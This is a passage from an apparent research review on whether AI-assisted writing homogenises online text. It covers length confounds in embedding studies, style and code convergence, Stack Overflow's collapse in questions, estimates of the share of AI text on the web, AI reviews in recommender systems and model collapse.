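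To test whether length could produce this, Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut them to different lengths. The average similarity between comments was 0.904 at ten words and 0.968 at 150. This difference is eight times the reported break, even though the writers and topics were the same. Only mpnet's score stayed nearly flat. BGE's rose from 0.452 to 0.612, so training a model to compare sentences doesn't necessarily prevent length from affecting its scores.

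Averaging probably explains much of this. DeBERTa's embedding of a comment is the average of the embeddings of its word fragments. An average over 150 words varies less between comments than an average over ten, just as the average of 150 dice rolls is nearly always close to 3.5.

In 2019, right-leaning users in r/AskConservatives wrote an average of 109 words per comment. By 2022 the average had fallen to 61, and then it held steady. Their similarity score fell and levelled off at the same time. The original analysis extended the downward trend past December 2022 and counted the gap between that line and the actual scores as convergence. By this method, a score that fell by 0.002 a year until the end of 2022 and then stayed flat would show a convergence of 0.006 three years later.

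Liu and Shu also ran a placebo test, replacing each comment with a random one of about the same length from any group and month. The replacements matched the originals only in length, but they reproduced 81 per cent of the difference between the two camps. Short comments may also differ in kind from long ones, so they built artificial forums by cutting one fixed pool of comments to the observed lengths. These forums reproduced 78 per cent of the difference. When they compared only comments of similar length, the difference was no longer significant under any of the three models.

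Comments also became more alike for a short time around the dates of 30 American political events, because everyone was discussing the same thing. The largest jump in similarity in r/AskALiberal came in the week of 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel. A simple before-and-after comparison would count that jump as part of ChatGPT's effect.

The corrected figures show one convergence, but it happened too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Left-leaning and right-leaning comments became much more alike in both forums between 2019 and 2022, and then stopped converging.

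### Longer answers on Stack Exchange

On Stack Exchange, answers got longer, and the DeBERTa score again suggested convergence. Liu and Shu sampled 575,000 answers posted between January 2018 and March 2024 on eight sites, four technical and four on subjects such as history and travel. The table shows the two largest technical sites and gives changes in similarity in standard deviations of the monthly scores.

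| After ChatGPT's release | Super User | Unix & Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers (words) | 103 to 109 | 95 to 110 |
| Change in similarity | +1.62 | +1.63 |
| Change with random answers of the same length | +1.90 | +2.09 |
| Change after allowing for length | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Monthly averages barely vary, so a few extra words per answer can be enough to produce a rise of 1.6 standard deviations. After controlling for length, Liu and Shu found no increase in uniformity on the technical sites in any model. ChatGPT may well have made the answers longer, but that isn't evidence that they make the same points.

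The result doesn't rule out a small cluster of similar AI answers, which would hardly move the average.

### Which studies are at risk

Liu and Shu found 31 studies that measure homogenisation or diversity with embeddings, and rated how exposed each is to the length problem. The table shows how many they rated at medium risk or higher.

| Embedding model | Studies of one period | Studies comparing periods |
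|---|---|---|
| General language model | 3 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Commercial embedding service | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Trained to compare sentences | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Other or unclear | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| All | 4 of 19 | 6 of 12 |

Studies that compare posts from different periods are riskier because post length tends to change over time. Liu and Shu therefore list the petition and Trustpilot studies as exposed to distortion from length, though only each study's own data can show whether it occurred. Length could explain part of the rise in similarity among petitions, but the Trustpilot study found no such rise.

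### A correction that reversed a real effect

Experiments are more reliable because they assign AI help at random. Liu and Shu tested for convergence in the 293 short stories from Doshi and Hauser's experiment. With the raw embeddings, stories by people who had received one AI idea were again more alike than stories written without AI, under all three models. The AI-assisted stories were also 10 to 17 per cent longer. After controlling for length, the effect under DeBERTa was 0.21 standard deviations and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

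A common correction then reversed the result. It subtracts the average embedding from each text's embedding, which removes what the texts all share, and rescales each remainder to a length of 1. After this correction, the AI-assisted stories seemed less alike than the others under every model.

The correction went wrong because the AI-assisted stories were already close to the average. Stretching every remainder to the same length keeps the directions and discards the distances. If places were compared only by their direction from a city centre, suburbs one kilometre north and one kilometre south of it would look very different, although they are only two kilometres apart. Two villages 50 kilometres to the north would look nearly identical, even if they were ten kilometres apart. Two of the three groups of writers had access to AI ideas, which made the problem worse by pulling the average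 towards their stories.

Liu and Shu suggest several remedies:

- Compare texts of similar length. They sorted comments into five bands by word count, measured similarity within each band and averaged the results, so a shift from short comments to long ones has much less influence on the score.
- Run the equal-length placebo and report it beside the main result.
- Use models trained to compare sentences, try more than one, and report how similar random pairs are.
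- Measure how far each text lies from the centre of its group, without stretching anything. On the stories, this recovered the original effect.
- Check whether texts share a topic or a way of writing.
- Try different starting years, and test the method on artificial data in which nothing happens. Liu and Shu's own method found a significant break in 10 to 15 per cent of such runs, when it should have done so in 5 per cent.

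Comparing texts only within length bands would miss convergence in length itself, for example if a tool led everyone to write 200-word reviews.

### Style in stories, news and abstracts

Embeddings mix style with subject matter. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) measured style separately, using more than 880,000 texts. They used about 778,000 of these to study changes over time: stories from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts, local news from the site Patch, and abstracts of computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv. For each text, they calculated five features of complexity, such as the proportion of different words and the distance between grammatically linked words. They then tracked, month by month, how much these features varied among texts.

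Variation shrank after ChatGPT's release in all three collections, though the evidence that AI caused it is uneven. For the abstracts, variation was already falling and then fell nearly three times as fast. For Patch, it dropped immediately, which is odd for a tool that people adopted gradually, and the share of articles flagged as AI-written didn't predict later changes in variation. For the Reddit stories, the flagged share did predict later changes, but the test used 20 months of past values and, judging by its degrees of freedom, estimated 41 coefficients from only 62 months of data.

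Length may be a problem here too. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* that the proportion of different words in a text depends on its length. If stories became more uniform in length, this proportion would vary less between them even if nobody's style changed. Sourati and colleagues excluded Reddit stories under 200 words, but their description of the measure includes no other adjustment for length.

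Their rewriting experiment is better evidence about cause. They took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had three models that are now old, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro, polish or rephrase them. Variation in complexity usually fell, in most cases by a fifth to a half. The main exception was when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. Variation then seemed to rise, though that could be chance.

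The experiment shows that polishing mostly preserves what a writer wanted to say. Embeddings of the original and the rewrite had a similarity above 0.95 in 87 per cent of cases, and four of the researchers who compared 20 pairs by hand found almost no differences in meaning. But every text in the experiment began with a person's own content, and people can also ask a chatbot for content, such as a story idea. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether online writing stayed as varied in content after ChatGPT.

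Polishing also removed clues about the writer. Sourati and colleagues trained software to guess traits such as age, gender and personality from other texts, including essays and US congressional speeches. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was about 0.06 lower for the rewritten versions. For age, the score fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 expected from random guessing. The software also overestimated how many of the writers were older, male or Democrats. If the same happens to reviews, readers will find it harder to tell whether a hotel guest is like them.

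Kosch and colleagues found no lasting convergence in 14,262 papers from CHI, a conference on how people use computers. Vocabulary became more varied, but papers with varied vocabulary can still share many phrases. Shared phrasing, a more direct measure of convergence, began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, and was back at its historical level in 2026.

### Code with the same wording but different methods

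Wording is easier to separate from content in software than in prose, because two programs can use the same method with different variable names, or different methods with the same names. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) studied 61,565 programs from 285 contests on Kaggle, where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. Everyone in a contest has the same task, so changes in topic are less of a problem than on Reddit.

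Programmers often set a "random seed", a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Almost any number will do, but many people choose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set a seed, about 42 per cent used the number 42 when ChatGPT came out, and 91.9 per cent did by May 2026. The monthly rise in that share went from 0.31 percentage points to about 1.23. Burtch writes that it tripled to 0.92, but in the regression 0.92 is the amount added to the earlier rate. The higher figure also fits the final share better.

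Burtch measured wording in general by counting the words and symbols in each program, giving more weight to rare ones, and measured approach with an embedding model made for searching code. In a test on 25 artificial programs, the word counts grouped programs with the same variable names, and the embeddings grouped programs that used the same method.

Burtch also calculated the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which a contest's programs differ. The calculation applies the entropy formula to the share of variation in each direction, then takes the exponential of the result. If the variation is spread evenly over 30 directions, the effective rank is 30.

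| Change in monthly trend after ChatGPT (95% range) | Wording | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between programs | −0.0017 (−0.0029 to −0.0005) | −0.0007 (−0.0021 to +0.0006) |
| Effective rank | −0.160 (−0.239 to −0.081) | +0.044 (−0.019 to +0.106) |

The distances alone don't establish that wording and approach behaved differently. The range for approach includes −0.0017, so approach may have converged as fast as wording. Burtch also calculated the distances using the same subtraction and stretching that reversed the story result.

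Effective rank is better evidence because it involves no stretching and the two ranges don't overlap. When ChatGPT came out, the wording of a contest's programs varied in about 33 directions. By mid-2026, it varied in about seven fewer than the earlier trend implied. But Burtch describes no adjustment for program length, and approaches were also slightly closer together in contests where more programs contained AI-style comments. Approach probably converged much less than wording, if it converged at all.

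Convergence was strongest in variable names and in routine steps such as loading and plotting data, and Burtch found none in the choice of machine-learning algorithm. Burtch attributes this to people telling an AI assistant what they care about and leaving the rest to its defaults. A reviewer might similarly tell a chatbot to say that the waiter was slow but let it choose the wording. However, Kaggle contestants can win prizes by finding a better approach than their rivals, and most reviewers have no comparable reason to be original.

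### Four measures of convergence

| Study | What it measured | Allowance for length | Result after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Shu | Embeddings of forum posts | Yes | No clear convergence |
| Sourati and colleagues | Spread of complexity features | Only a minimum length for stories | Less variation in style |
| Kosch and colleagues | Phrases shared between papers | Yes, for vocabulary | A rise from 2021, gone by 2026 |
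| Burtch | Word counts and embeddings of code | None described | Wording converged, approach not clearly |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. A story about a dragon and one about a divorce can use equally varied words and equally long sentences without sharing a single phrase. Sourati and colleagues would count the two as alike, while a comparison of embeddings would show them as very different. Such a comparison may also fail to detect a change in style among posts on many different subjects, because the subjects dominate the score. The studies give reasonable evidence that AI makes style more uniform, but little evidence so far that people on these sites make fewer distinct points.

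### Fewer people asking questions

A collection can also lose variety because people stop adding to it. Similarity scores don't measure this loss, because ten posts can have the same average similarity as ten thousand.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow, Stack Exchange's site for programmers, with similar sites and found that its activity fell after ChatGPT's release. Activity fell by 25 per cent within six months, and fell most for the most widely used programming languages, according to a summary in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026).

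That now looks like a mild beginning. The table uses figures from KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The number of questions fell by an average of 7 per cent a year between the peak and ChatGPT's release, and has fallen by about 71 per cent a year since then. The real decline is probably steeper, because the counts leave out deleted questions, and moderators and users have had longer to delete old ones.

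Questions on Stack Exchange's site for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). AI is very likely the main reason, but some of the site's trouble started earlier. The share of accepted answers that came from its highest-rated users had already dropped from 53.5 per cent in 2020 to 10.9 per cent in 2022.

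Easy questions have disappeared fastest. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that basic questions about the programming language Python fell from about a third of the total to 7 per cent within three years of ChatGPT's release, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 per cent. The mix of topics also became more even because rare topics grew relative to common ones, so the site would look more varied if measured by topic entropy.

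But by November 2025, the total number of questions across 30 languages was about 80 per cent below its earlier trend. If Python questions fell by the same proportion, only 20 remained of every 100 expected. About 11 of those 20 would be advanced, compared with 15 of the original 100, so advanced questions would have become rarer even though their share more than tripled.

Posting held up much better on Reddit. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 forums for practical advice, such as legal or computer help, with 90 hobby forums. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice forums rose by 5.1 per cent relative to the hobby forums. The rise could be due to chance, but the margin of error rules out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent.

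Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated the comparison at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT couldn't have had any effect. Forums for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, lost 18 per cent of their posts after ChatGPT's release, but they had been losing about as much every year before it. They argue that similar declines already under way could explain the early estimates for other sites, including the 25 per cent for Stack Overflow. Such declines can't plausibly explain a loss of 99 per cent in under four years.

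The two sites may differ because many programming errors have a standard solution that a chatbot can supply, while someone with a difficult landlord may want to hear from people who have had one. Reviews are more like the second case because they draw on first-hand experience, such as a stay at a hotel, that a chatbot doesn't have.

According to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the site's head of community said in October 2026 that people predicting its demise were confusing a change in how people reach knowledge with the loss of that knowledge. The old answers are still there, but when a programmer asks a chatbot about software released this year, the exchange leaves no public page where other people could correct the answer or suggest a different one.

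## AI text on the web as a whole

AI text was spreading across the rest of the web while questions were disappearing from Stack Overflow. In 2026 several teams estimated how much of it there is, and their headline figures ranged from 10 to 35 per cent. The figures differ mostly because the teams counted different things.

### New pages and all pages

The highest figure is for new pages. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found that Pangram, a commercial AI detector, classified about 35 per cent of them as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, up from practically none before ChatGPT's release. They drew their sample from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves dated copies of web pages. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they aimed to collect 10,000 addresses that the Archive had first saved that month, with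 no more than one from any website. They tested only English pages with a paragraph of at least 100 words.

That figure includes both sites a model wrote alone and sites where someone used a chatbot to polish a draft. "New" means new to the Archive, which may first save a page long after it was published. Because each website contributes one page, a local plumber's site counts as much as a national newspaper's.

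Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated the share of all web pages, old and new, that contain AI text. They sampled 5.1 million pages in many languages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly scans the web. In August 2026, 23.6 per cent of pages with at least 500 characters of main text contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

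The two figures are compatible because the web still holds many pages from before ChatGPT. Suppose 600 of 1,000 pages predate ChatGPT and contain no AI text, while 35 per cent of the other 400 contain some. Then 140 pages, or 14 per cent of the total, contain AI text. If people add another 400 pages with the same 35 per cent, the overall share rises to 20 per cent even though new pages are no more likely to contain AI text than before. The two figures also come from different dates. If growth was steady after January 2025, only about 13 or 14 per cent of all pages contained AI text in May 2025, when about 35 per cent of new ones did.

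The same gap appears within a single sample. In a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI in 10 per cent of English pages from July 2026, but in 35 per cent of those published after ChatGPT's release. However, according to the study's published methodology, only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date. Pages with dates may differ from the rest, so the match with the Internet Archive figure could be partly chance.

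The gap between Pew's 10 per cent and Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 32.8 per cent for English pages is harder to explain. Much of it probably comes from pages with little text. The higher estimate covers only pages with at least 500 characters, which made up 58 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl. If none of the shorter pages contained AI text, the estimate would fall to about 19 per cent. Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag 13 to 19 per cent of all English pages. They say this range brackets Pew's 10 per cent, but 10 per cent is below it. Pew may also have set the detector more strictly, since it wrongly flagged only about 1 per cent of English pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5 per cent for Visokay and colleagues.

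AI text is also spread very unevenly:

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI text |
|---|---|
| Only in English | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .org addresses | 14.6% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |
| On the most central sites | 11.6% |
| On the least central sites | 27.5% |

Visokay and colleagues used PageRank to measure how central each site is. PageRank gives a site a high score when many other well-linked sites link to it. The top of the six groups includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, while the bottom groups include a German hair salon and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The bottom two groups contain about 70 per cent of the pages and account for 79 per cent of the growth in AI text since December 2021. The differences between groups remain when the researchers compare pages with the same mix of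 languages, lengths and address types.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A detector's raw count can be too high or too low. If it catches a share s of AI text and wrongly flags a share e of human text, and AI text makes up a share p of all pages, then the flagged share is

f = p × s + (1 − p) × e

Solving for p gives

p = (f − e) ÷ (s − e)

Suppose a detector flags 10 per cent of pages, catches 90 per cent of AI text and wrongly flags 2 per cent of human text. Then the true share of AI pages, p, is 0.08 ÷ 0.88, or about 9 per cent. Out of 10,000 pages, AI wrote about 909, and the detector catches 818 of them. It also flags 182 of the 9,091 human pages, for a total of 1,000 flagged pages.

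The two errors nearly cancel out in this example, but they needn't:

| AI text caught | Human text wrongly flagged | True share if 10% is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 5% | 5.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 2% | 16.7% |

Visokay and colleagues measured their detectors' false alarm rates on pages from before 2022, when the web contained almost no AI text. Their main detector was an openly available version of Pangram, set to flag 1 per cent of human text in standard test collections. It flagged 4.5 per cent of the pre-2022 pages written only in English and 28.5 per cent of those that mixed English with another language. Mixed pages are about a quarter of the total, so their false alarms alone would add about seven percentage points to an uncorrected estimate. The errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates were triggering the detector.

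No comparable check exists for the AI text a detector misses, because nobody has a large set of ordinary web pages known to be written by AI. The researchers had to rely on test collections, in which some of the text came from 2023 models. In languages other than English, the detector caught only 36 per cent of the AI text in these tests. The estimate for non-English pages is therefore uncertain, and ranged from 13 to 18 per cent under different reasonable assumptions.

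The overall estimate's 95 per cent range, 22.9 to 24.4 per cent, understates the uncertainty because the researchers assumed that the detector's accuracy changed once, around the start of 2022, and then stayed the same. When they let the rate of false alarms keep changing in a small trial, the estimate for the end of the period fell to between 9 and 22 per cent, depending on how much change they allowed. A second detector, Binoculars, did little better than chance on these pages, so it could not help to resolve this uncertainty.

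Newer models make AI text harder to detect. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, used Binoculars to find websites that consist mostly of AI text. It missed only about 2 per cent of the sites they had built with older models, but all 67 that they generated with a commercial website builder in September 2026. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. The commercial version of Pangram caught all the new sites from the website builder, but would have cost more than 300 times as much to use for the whole study.

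If a detector catches a smaller share of AI text over time, it can completely miss growth in that text. Suppose AI text doubles from 20 to 40 per cent of pages while the share the detector catches falls from 90 to 45 per cent. With 2 per cent false alarms, the share of pages flagged would go from 19.6 to 19.2 per cent. Something similar may have happened in He and Govindan's data, where the measured share of sites consisting mostly of AI text fell from 25 per cent among those Common Crawl first saved in the first half of 2025 to 20.9 per cent among those first saved in early 2026.

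### Six beliefs about AI text

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common beliefs about how AI text affects the web. They asked 853 people, nearly all in the United States, whether they agreed with each belief. They then calculated one number per belief from each month's web pages and checked whether it rose or fell with the share of AI text. The table gives the correlations, which can range from −1 to 1. With 33 months of data, a correlation needs to be stronger than about 0.34 in either direction to be statistically significant. Brackets mark correlations that aren't significant.

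| Belief | What the researchers measured each month | Correlation with AI text | People who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas shrinks | Mean pairwise similarity of embeddings | +0.47 | 60.9% |
| Writing becomes artificially cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | +0.56 | 72.0% |
| False information becomes more common | Share of checked claims that were false | (−0.19) | 75.1% |
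| Articles link less to outside sources | Links per 1,000 words | (−0.12) | 69.9% |
| Texts get longer but contain less | How much a compression program can shrink the text | (−0.02) | 60.7% |
| Individual styles disappear | Three-character sequences that pages share | (+0.24) | 83.0% |

Most people agreed with all six beliefs, and the web data supported two of them. (The survey figures for false information add up to 110 per cent, so the 75.1 may be a misprint for 65.1.) Across the six beliefs, among people with an opinion either way, 88 per cent of those who rarely use AI agreed, compared with 76 per cent of regular users.

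The public may still be right about the other four, because some of the tests could hardly have detected an effect. To measure accuracy, 50 paid fact-checkers each looked up at most five claims from each of five pages, which makes no more than 1,250 claims, or about 38 a month. If 5 per cent of claims on the web are false, a month's sample would contain about two false ones, and one more would raise that month's error rate by half. The measure also counts a claim as false only if reliable sources contradict it, so the invented survey of parents in the British petition draft would probably have counted as "not enough evidence".

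The test for longer but emptier texts measured only their repetitiveness, not their length. The link count seems to have included links to other pages on the same site, which don't point readers to outside sources.

The most widely held belief was about style, but the measure of style is crude because it relies on three-character sequences. Those in "the food" include "the", "foo" and "ood", which depend on the subject at least as much as on the writer's style. The result is also imprecise, since a correlation of 0.24 over 33 months has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.54. That interval includes the 0.47 for similarity of meaning, so the data don't show that style and meaning behaved differently. Sourati and colleagues, who measured features such as sentence complexity, did find that style became more uniform.

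Bestvater and colleagues instead counted specific features typical of AI writing. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes became about twice as common between early 2023 and early 2026, and words such as "delve" and "tapestry" became more than twice as common. But most of the increase in those words came within the first year, when the sample contained few pages known to have been published after the release. From the second half of 2023 to early 2026, use of the words rose by only 21 per cent, while em dashes became 2.7 times as common. Some features of AI writing have clearly spread, but such counts can't measure how much variety remains in other respects.

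### How much narrower is the web?

The correlation between AI text and similarity is weak evidence that one caused the other. The share of AI text grew over the whole period, so it would correlate with anything else that grew, such as the proportion of company websites among the pages the Archive saved. A better test would be whether similarity rose most in the months when AI text increased most, but Dolezal and colleagues don't report this.

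They also compared the two kinds of site directly, which avoids the problem of shared trends. Sites with AI text had an average similarity to one another of 0.0701, 33 per cent higher than the 0.0526 for human-written sites. But the two groups may have covered different subjects, and sites about the same subject tend to be more alike whoever wrote them. In He and Govindan's Common Crawl sample, 80 per cent of sites consisting mostly of AI text had a clear financial motive, such as selling a service or showing advertisements, compared with 60 per cent of other sites.

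Length could also contribute, as it did on Reddit. Dolezal and colleagues do not describe controlling for it, and Visokay and colleagues found AI text on about 30 per cent of long pages but only 15 per cent of short ones. Comparing AI and human pages of similar length from the same kind of business would control for both factors.

Even if AI caused the whole difference, it would have made the web only slightly more uniform. When 35 per cent of sites contain AI text, about 12 per cent of pairs consist of two such sites. If only those pairs are more alike, average similarity rises by about 4 per cent, from 0.0526 to about 0.0547. A rise in similarity also does not mean that the range of opinions shrank, since pages that disagree can have similar embeddings.

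The change in tone would be much easier to notice. Sites with AI text had an average positive sentiment score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the others, so the average across all new sites would rise from 0.34 to about 0.47. This fits the experiment in which tuned models wrote only positive reviews of books that divided human readers. Part of the difference probably comes from the kind of site again, since businesses described themselves positively long before ChatGPT. The software also scored only the first 500 characters of each page, where a company is likely to put its sales pitch.

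### How much of it do people read?

Counting pages does not account for whether anyone visits them. He and Govindan found 18 websites, with over 290,000 posts in total, that share one advertising account. Each site covers a narrow subject, such as eggs, and is attributed to a single fictitious author. If hardly anyone visits these sites, they have almost no effect on what people read, whether they are counted as 18 sites or as more than 290,000 pages.

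PageRank can be used to adjust roughly for how often pages are visited, because it estimates how often someone clicking on links at random would end up on each site. The most central group of sites has only about 4 per cent of the pages with enough text but 30 per cent of these imagined visits. Weighting Visokay and colleagues' estimates by these visits suggests that between 16 and 21 per cent of visits land on a page with AI text, compared with 23.6 per cent of pages that contain it. Many real readers return to a few familiar sites instead of clicking at random, so the true difference may be larger.

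Search results are closer to what people see than the web as a whole is. Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan searched Microsoft's Bing for the titles of 10,000 articles from the instruction site wikiHow. In 44 per cent of these searches, at least one of the top ten results came from a site that consists mostly of AI text, and in 64 per cent, at least one of the top 20 did. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others, at a median position of 12 compared with 11.

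AI text was less dominant than those percentages suggest. The researchers identified 2,470 such sites, which appeared about six times each and so made up roughly 15,000 of the 200,000 results, or about 7.5 per cent. The true share was higher, because the method could classify fewer than a third of the sites in the results and misses text from newer models. Even so, most results in 2025 probably led to other kinds of sites. The searches were also all for instructions, where a generic article may be good enough to rank well. Someone looking for a particular newspaper or a friend's blog would have seen fewer AI sites.

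People who run sites consisting mostly of AI text also seem to make less effort to keep their readers. Of these sites, 2.3 per cent used newsletter services or similar audience-building tools, compared with 7.1 per cent of other sites. Most readers of these sites probably arrive through a search, read one page and leave.

None of these studies measures how many online reviews contain AI text. Visokay and colleagues excluded short texts such as individual reviews and comments, and their detectors classified a page of twenty reviews as a single document. Common Crawl also can't reach pages behind a login or on sites that block it. The share of AI text in the reviews people read could therefore be much higher or lower than the web-wide figures. Pages that people never read can still affect language models, because developers use Common Crawl to train them.

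## Recommender systems and language models that learn from AI-assisted text

Travel sites and shops feed reviews into recommender systems, which predict what each customer will like and choose what to show. If AI changes how people write reviews, it may also change which hotels other customers see, stay in and review next. AI summaries can influence later reviewers too, but a recommender's influence is harder to notice because customers don't see the hotels it leaves out.

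### Two substitutes for 56,593 hotel reviews

Ziv, Unger and Geva (2026), in *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems*, tested how learning from AI text affects a recommender. They took 56,593 English Tripadvisor reviews written between 2002 and 2012, before ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, write two substitutes for each.

For the rewritten version, the model received the guest's own review, the overall star rating and any ratings for aspects such as cleanliness. It had to improve the review and make it match the star rating. For the generated version, it received only the ratings and facts such as the hotel's name, address and class.

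| | Human | Rewritten | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (words) | 188 | 265 | 201 |
| Different words in the whole collection | 193,493 | 103,269 | 18,299 |
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Emotions that dominate at least one review (of 28) | 22 | 14 | 9 |

The last two rows come from a random sample of 1,000 reviews. Some of the lost vocabulary is probably just misspellings. The rewritten reviews are 41 per cent longer than the originals, which may explain part of their rise in similarity. Length is a poor explanation for the generated reviews, which are only 7 per cent longer but much more alike.

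### Predicting a guest's next rating

The recommender was a neural network that predicted how many stars a user would give a hotel. It used the identities of the user and the hotel, the user's recent reviews, and recent reviews of the hotel. Ziv and colleagues held back each user's latest rating and compared it with the prediction.

In a second test, the network ranked one hotel that the user had given five stars against 99 that the user hadn't reviewed. It scored 1 for ranking the reviewed hotel first, ½ for ranking it second and so on, and 0 if that hotel wasn't in the top ten. The rating error in the table is the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes.

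| Reviews the network used | Rating error (stars) | Average ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.154 | 0.061 |
| Generated | 1.052 | 0.063 |
| Rewritten | 1.029 | 0.067 |
| Human | 1.014 | 0.078 |

Human-written reviews improved the recommender's rating predictions and hotel rankings more than AI-rewritten or AI-generated reviews did. Compared with using no reviews, rewritten reviews gave 89 per cent of the reduction in rating error that human reviews gave, and generated reviews gave 73 per cent. The gap was much larger for ranking, where rewritten reviews gave only about a third of the improvement and generated reviews about an eighth. The recommender did not rank hotels significantly better with either kind of AI text than with no reviews. Ranking is closer to what a travel site does, because customers see a list of hotels rather than predicted ratings.

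The generated reviews contain no information about the stay beyond the ratings and hotel facts used to produce them. Their benefit may have come only from supplying the ratings for cleanliness and service, which the network without reviews did not receive. Giving the network those ratings directly would test this, and would take much less computation than generating 56,593 reviews.

A network trained on human reviews did just as well when given generated reviews at prediction time (its error was 1.011, compared with 1.014 for human reviews). The researchers take this as a sign that training on human text makes a recommender robust. But if human reviews contain useful details that generated ones lack, losing them should have made the predictions worse. Chance may explain part of the gap between the networks, because the researchers fixed the random seeds and report a single figure for each.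 Training the same network from several random starting points would show how much its error varies.

Platforms can choose which reviews to train on and the tone of any text they generate. When Ziv and colleagues generated encouraging, constructive or critical reviews, the rating error fell from 1.052 to between 1.030 and 1.038. All three tones helped, even though each was used for good and bad hotels alike. The researchers recommend training on human reviews where they exist and using generated ones for hotels or users with few reviews. A platform could do this without publishing the generated text, so customers wouldn't know it had influenced their recommendations.

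The experiment replaced every review and ran for one round. On a real site, only some reviews would involve AI, and the recommendations would influence who wrote later reviews. Ziv and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that recommenders may increasingly favour AI text as it becomes common, but they didn't test whether this happens.

### How model collapse works

Researchers have studied the effects of repeated rounds of training much more closely for language models than for recommender systems. Visokay and colleagues point out that developers train language models on text from the web, so earlier models increasingly influence the style and conventions of newer ones. The main worry is model collapse, the loss of variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

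Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish two stages of model collapse. Early on, a model loses rare content. Later, its output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less. The main cause is that each model learns from a limited sample. Errors can also build up because a model is too simple for the data or its training procedure is imperfect.

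If one hotel review in 100 mentions the library, a random sample of 100 reviews has a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no mention of it. A model trained only on a sample without the library won't write about libraries, and neither will later models trained only on its output. A larger sample is less likely to omit the library, but it can still omit rarer details. In a sample of a million reviews, a detail that appears in one review in a million has the same 37 per cent chance of being missing.

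The same thing happens when review lengths follow a bell curve, for example one with a mean of 100 words and a standard deviation of 20 words (a variance of 400).

1. Draw 100 lengths from the curve.
2. Fit a new bell curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those 100 lengths most probable. The mean is their average, and the variance is their average squared distance from that average.
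3. Draw 100 lengths from the new curve, fit again and repeat.

The draws lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance is on average only 99 per cent of the one before. After t rounds,

expected variance = 400 × 0.99ᵗ

The average variance is then 396 after one round, 362 after ten and 242 after 50, which is about 61 per cent of the original. In a typical run, only about 36 per cent remains after 50 rounds. The average is higher because a few runs keep a large variance.

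The missing variance of 158 becomes uncertainty about the mean, which shifts a little each round. After 50 rounds, the mean has a standard deviation of about 12.6 words. If a hundred developers each ran this procedure separately, they would get mostly narrow curves around different averages, and their pooled output would be about as varied as the original. So the loss of variety is worst when everyone relies on the same model.

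Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar result with a corrected variance formula, which divides by 99 instead of 100. The expected variance then stays at 400, but in the long run the variance still falls to zero with probability one. This happens because random rises and falls multiply. For example, a 20 per cent rise followed by a 20 per cent fall leaves 96 per cent of the starting variance.

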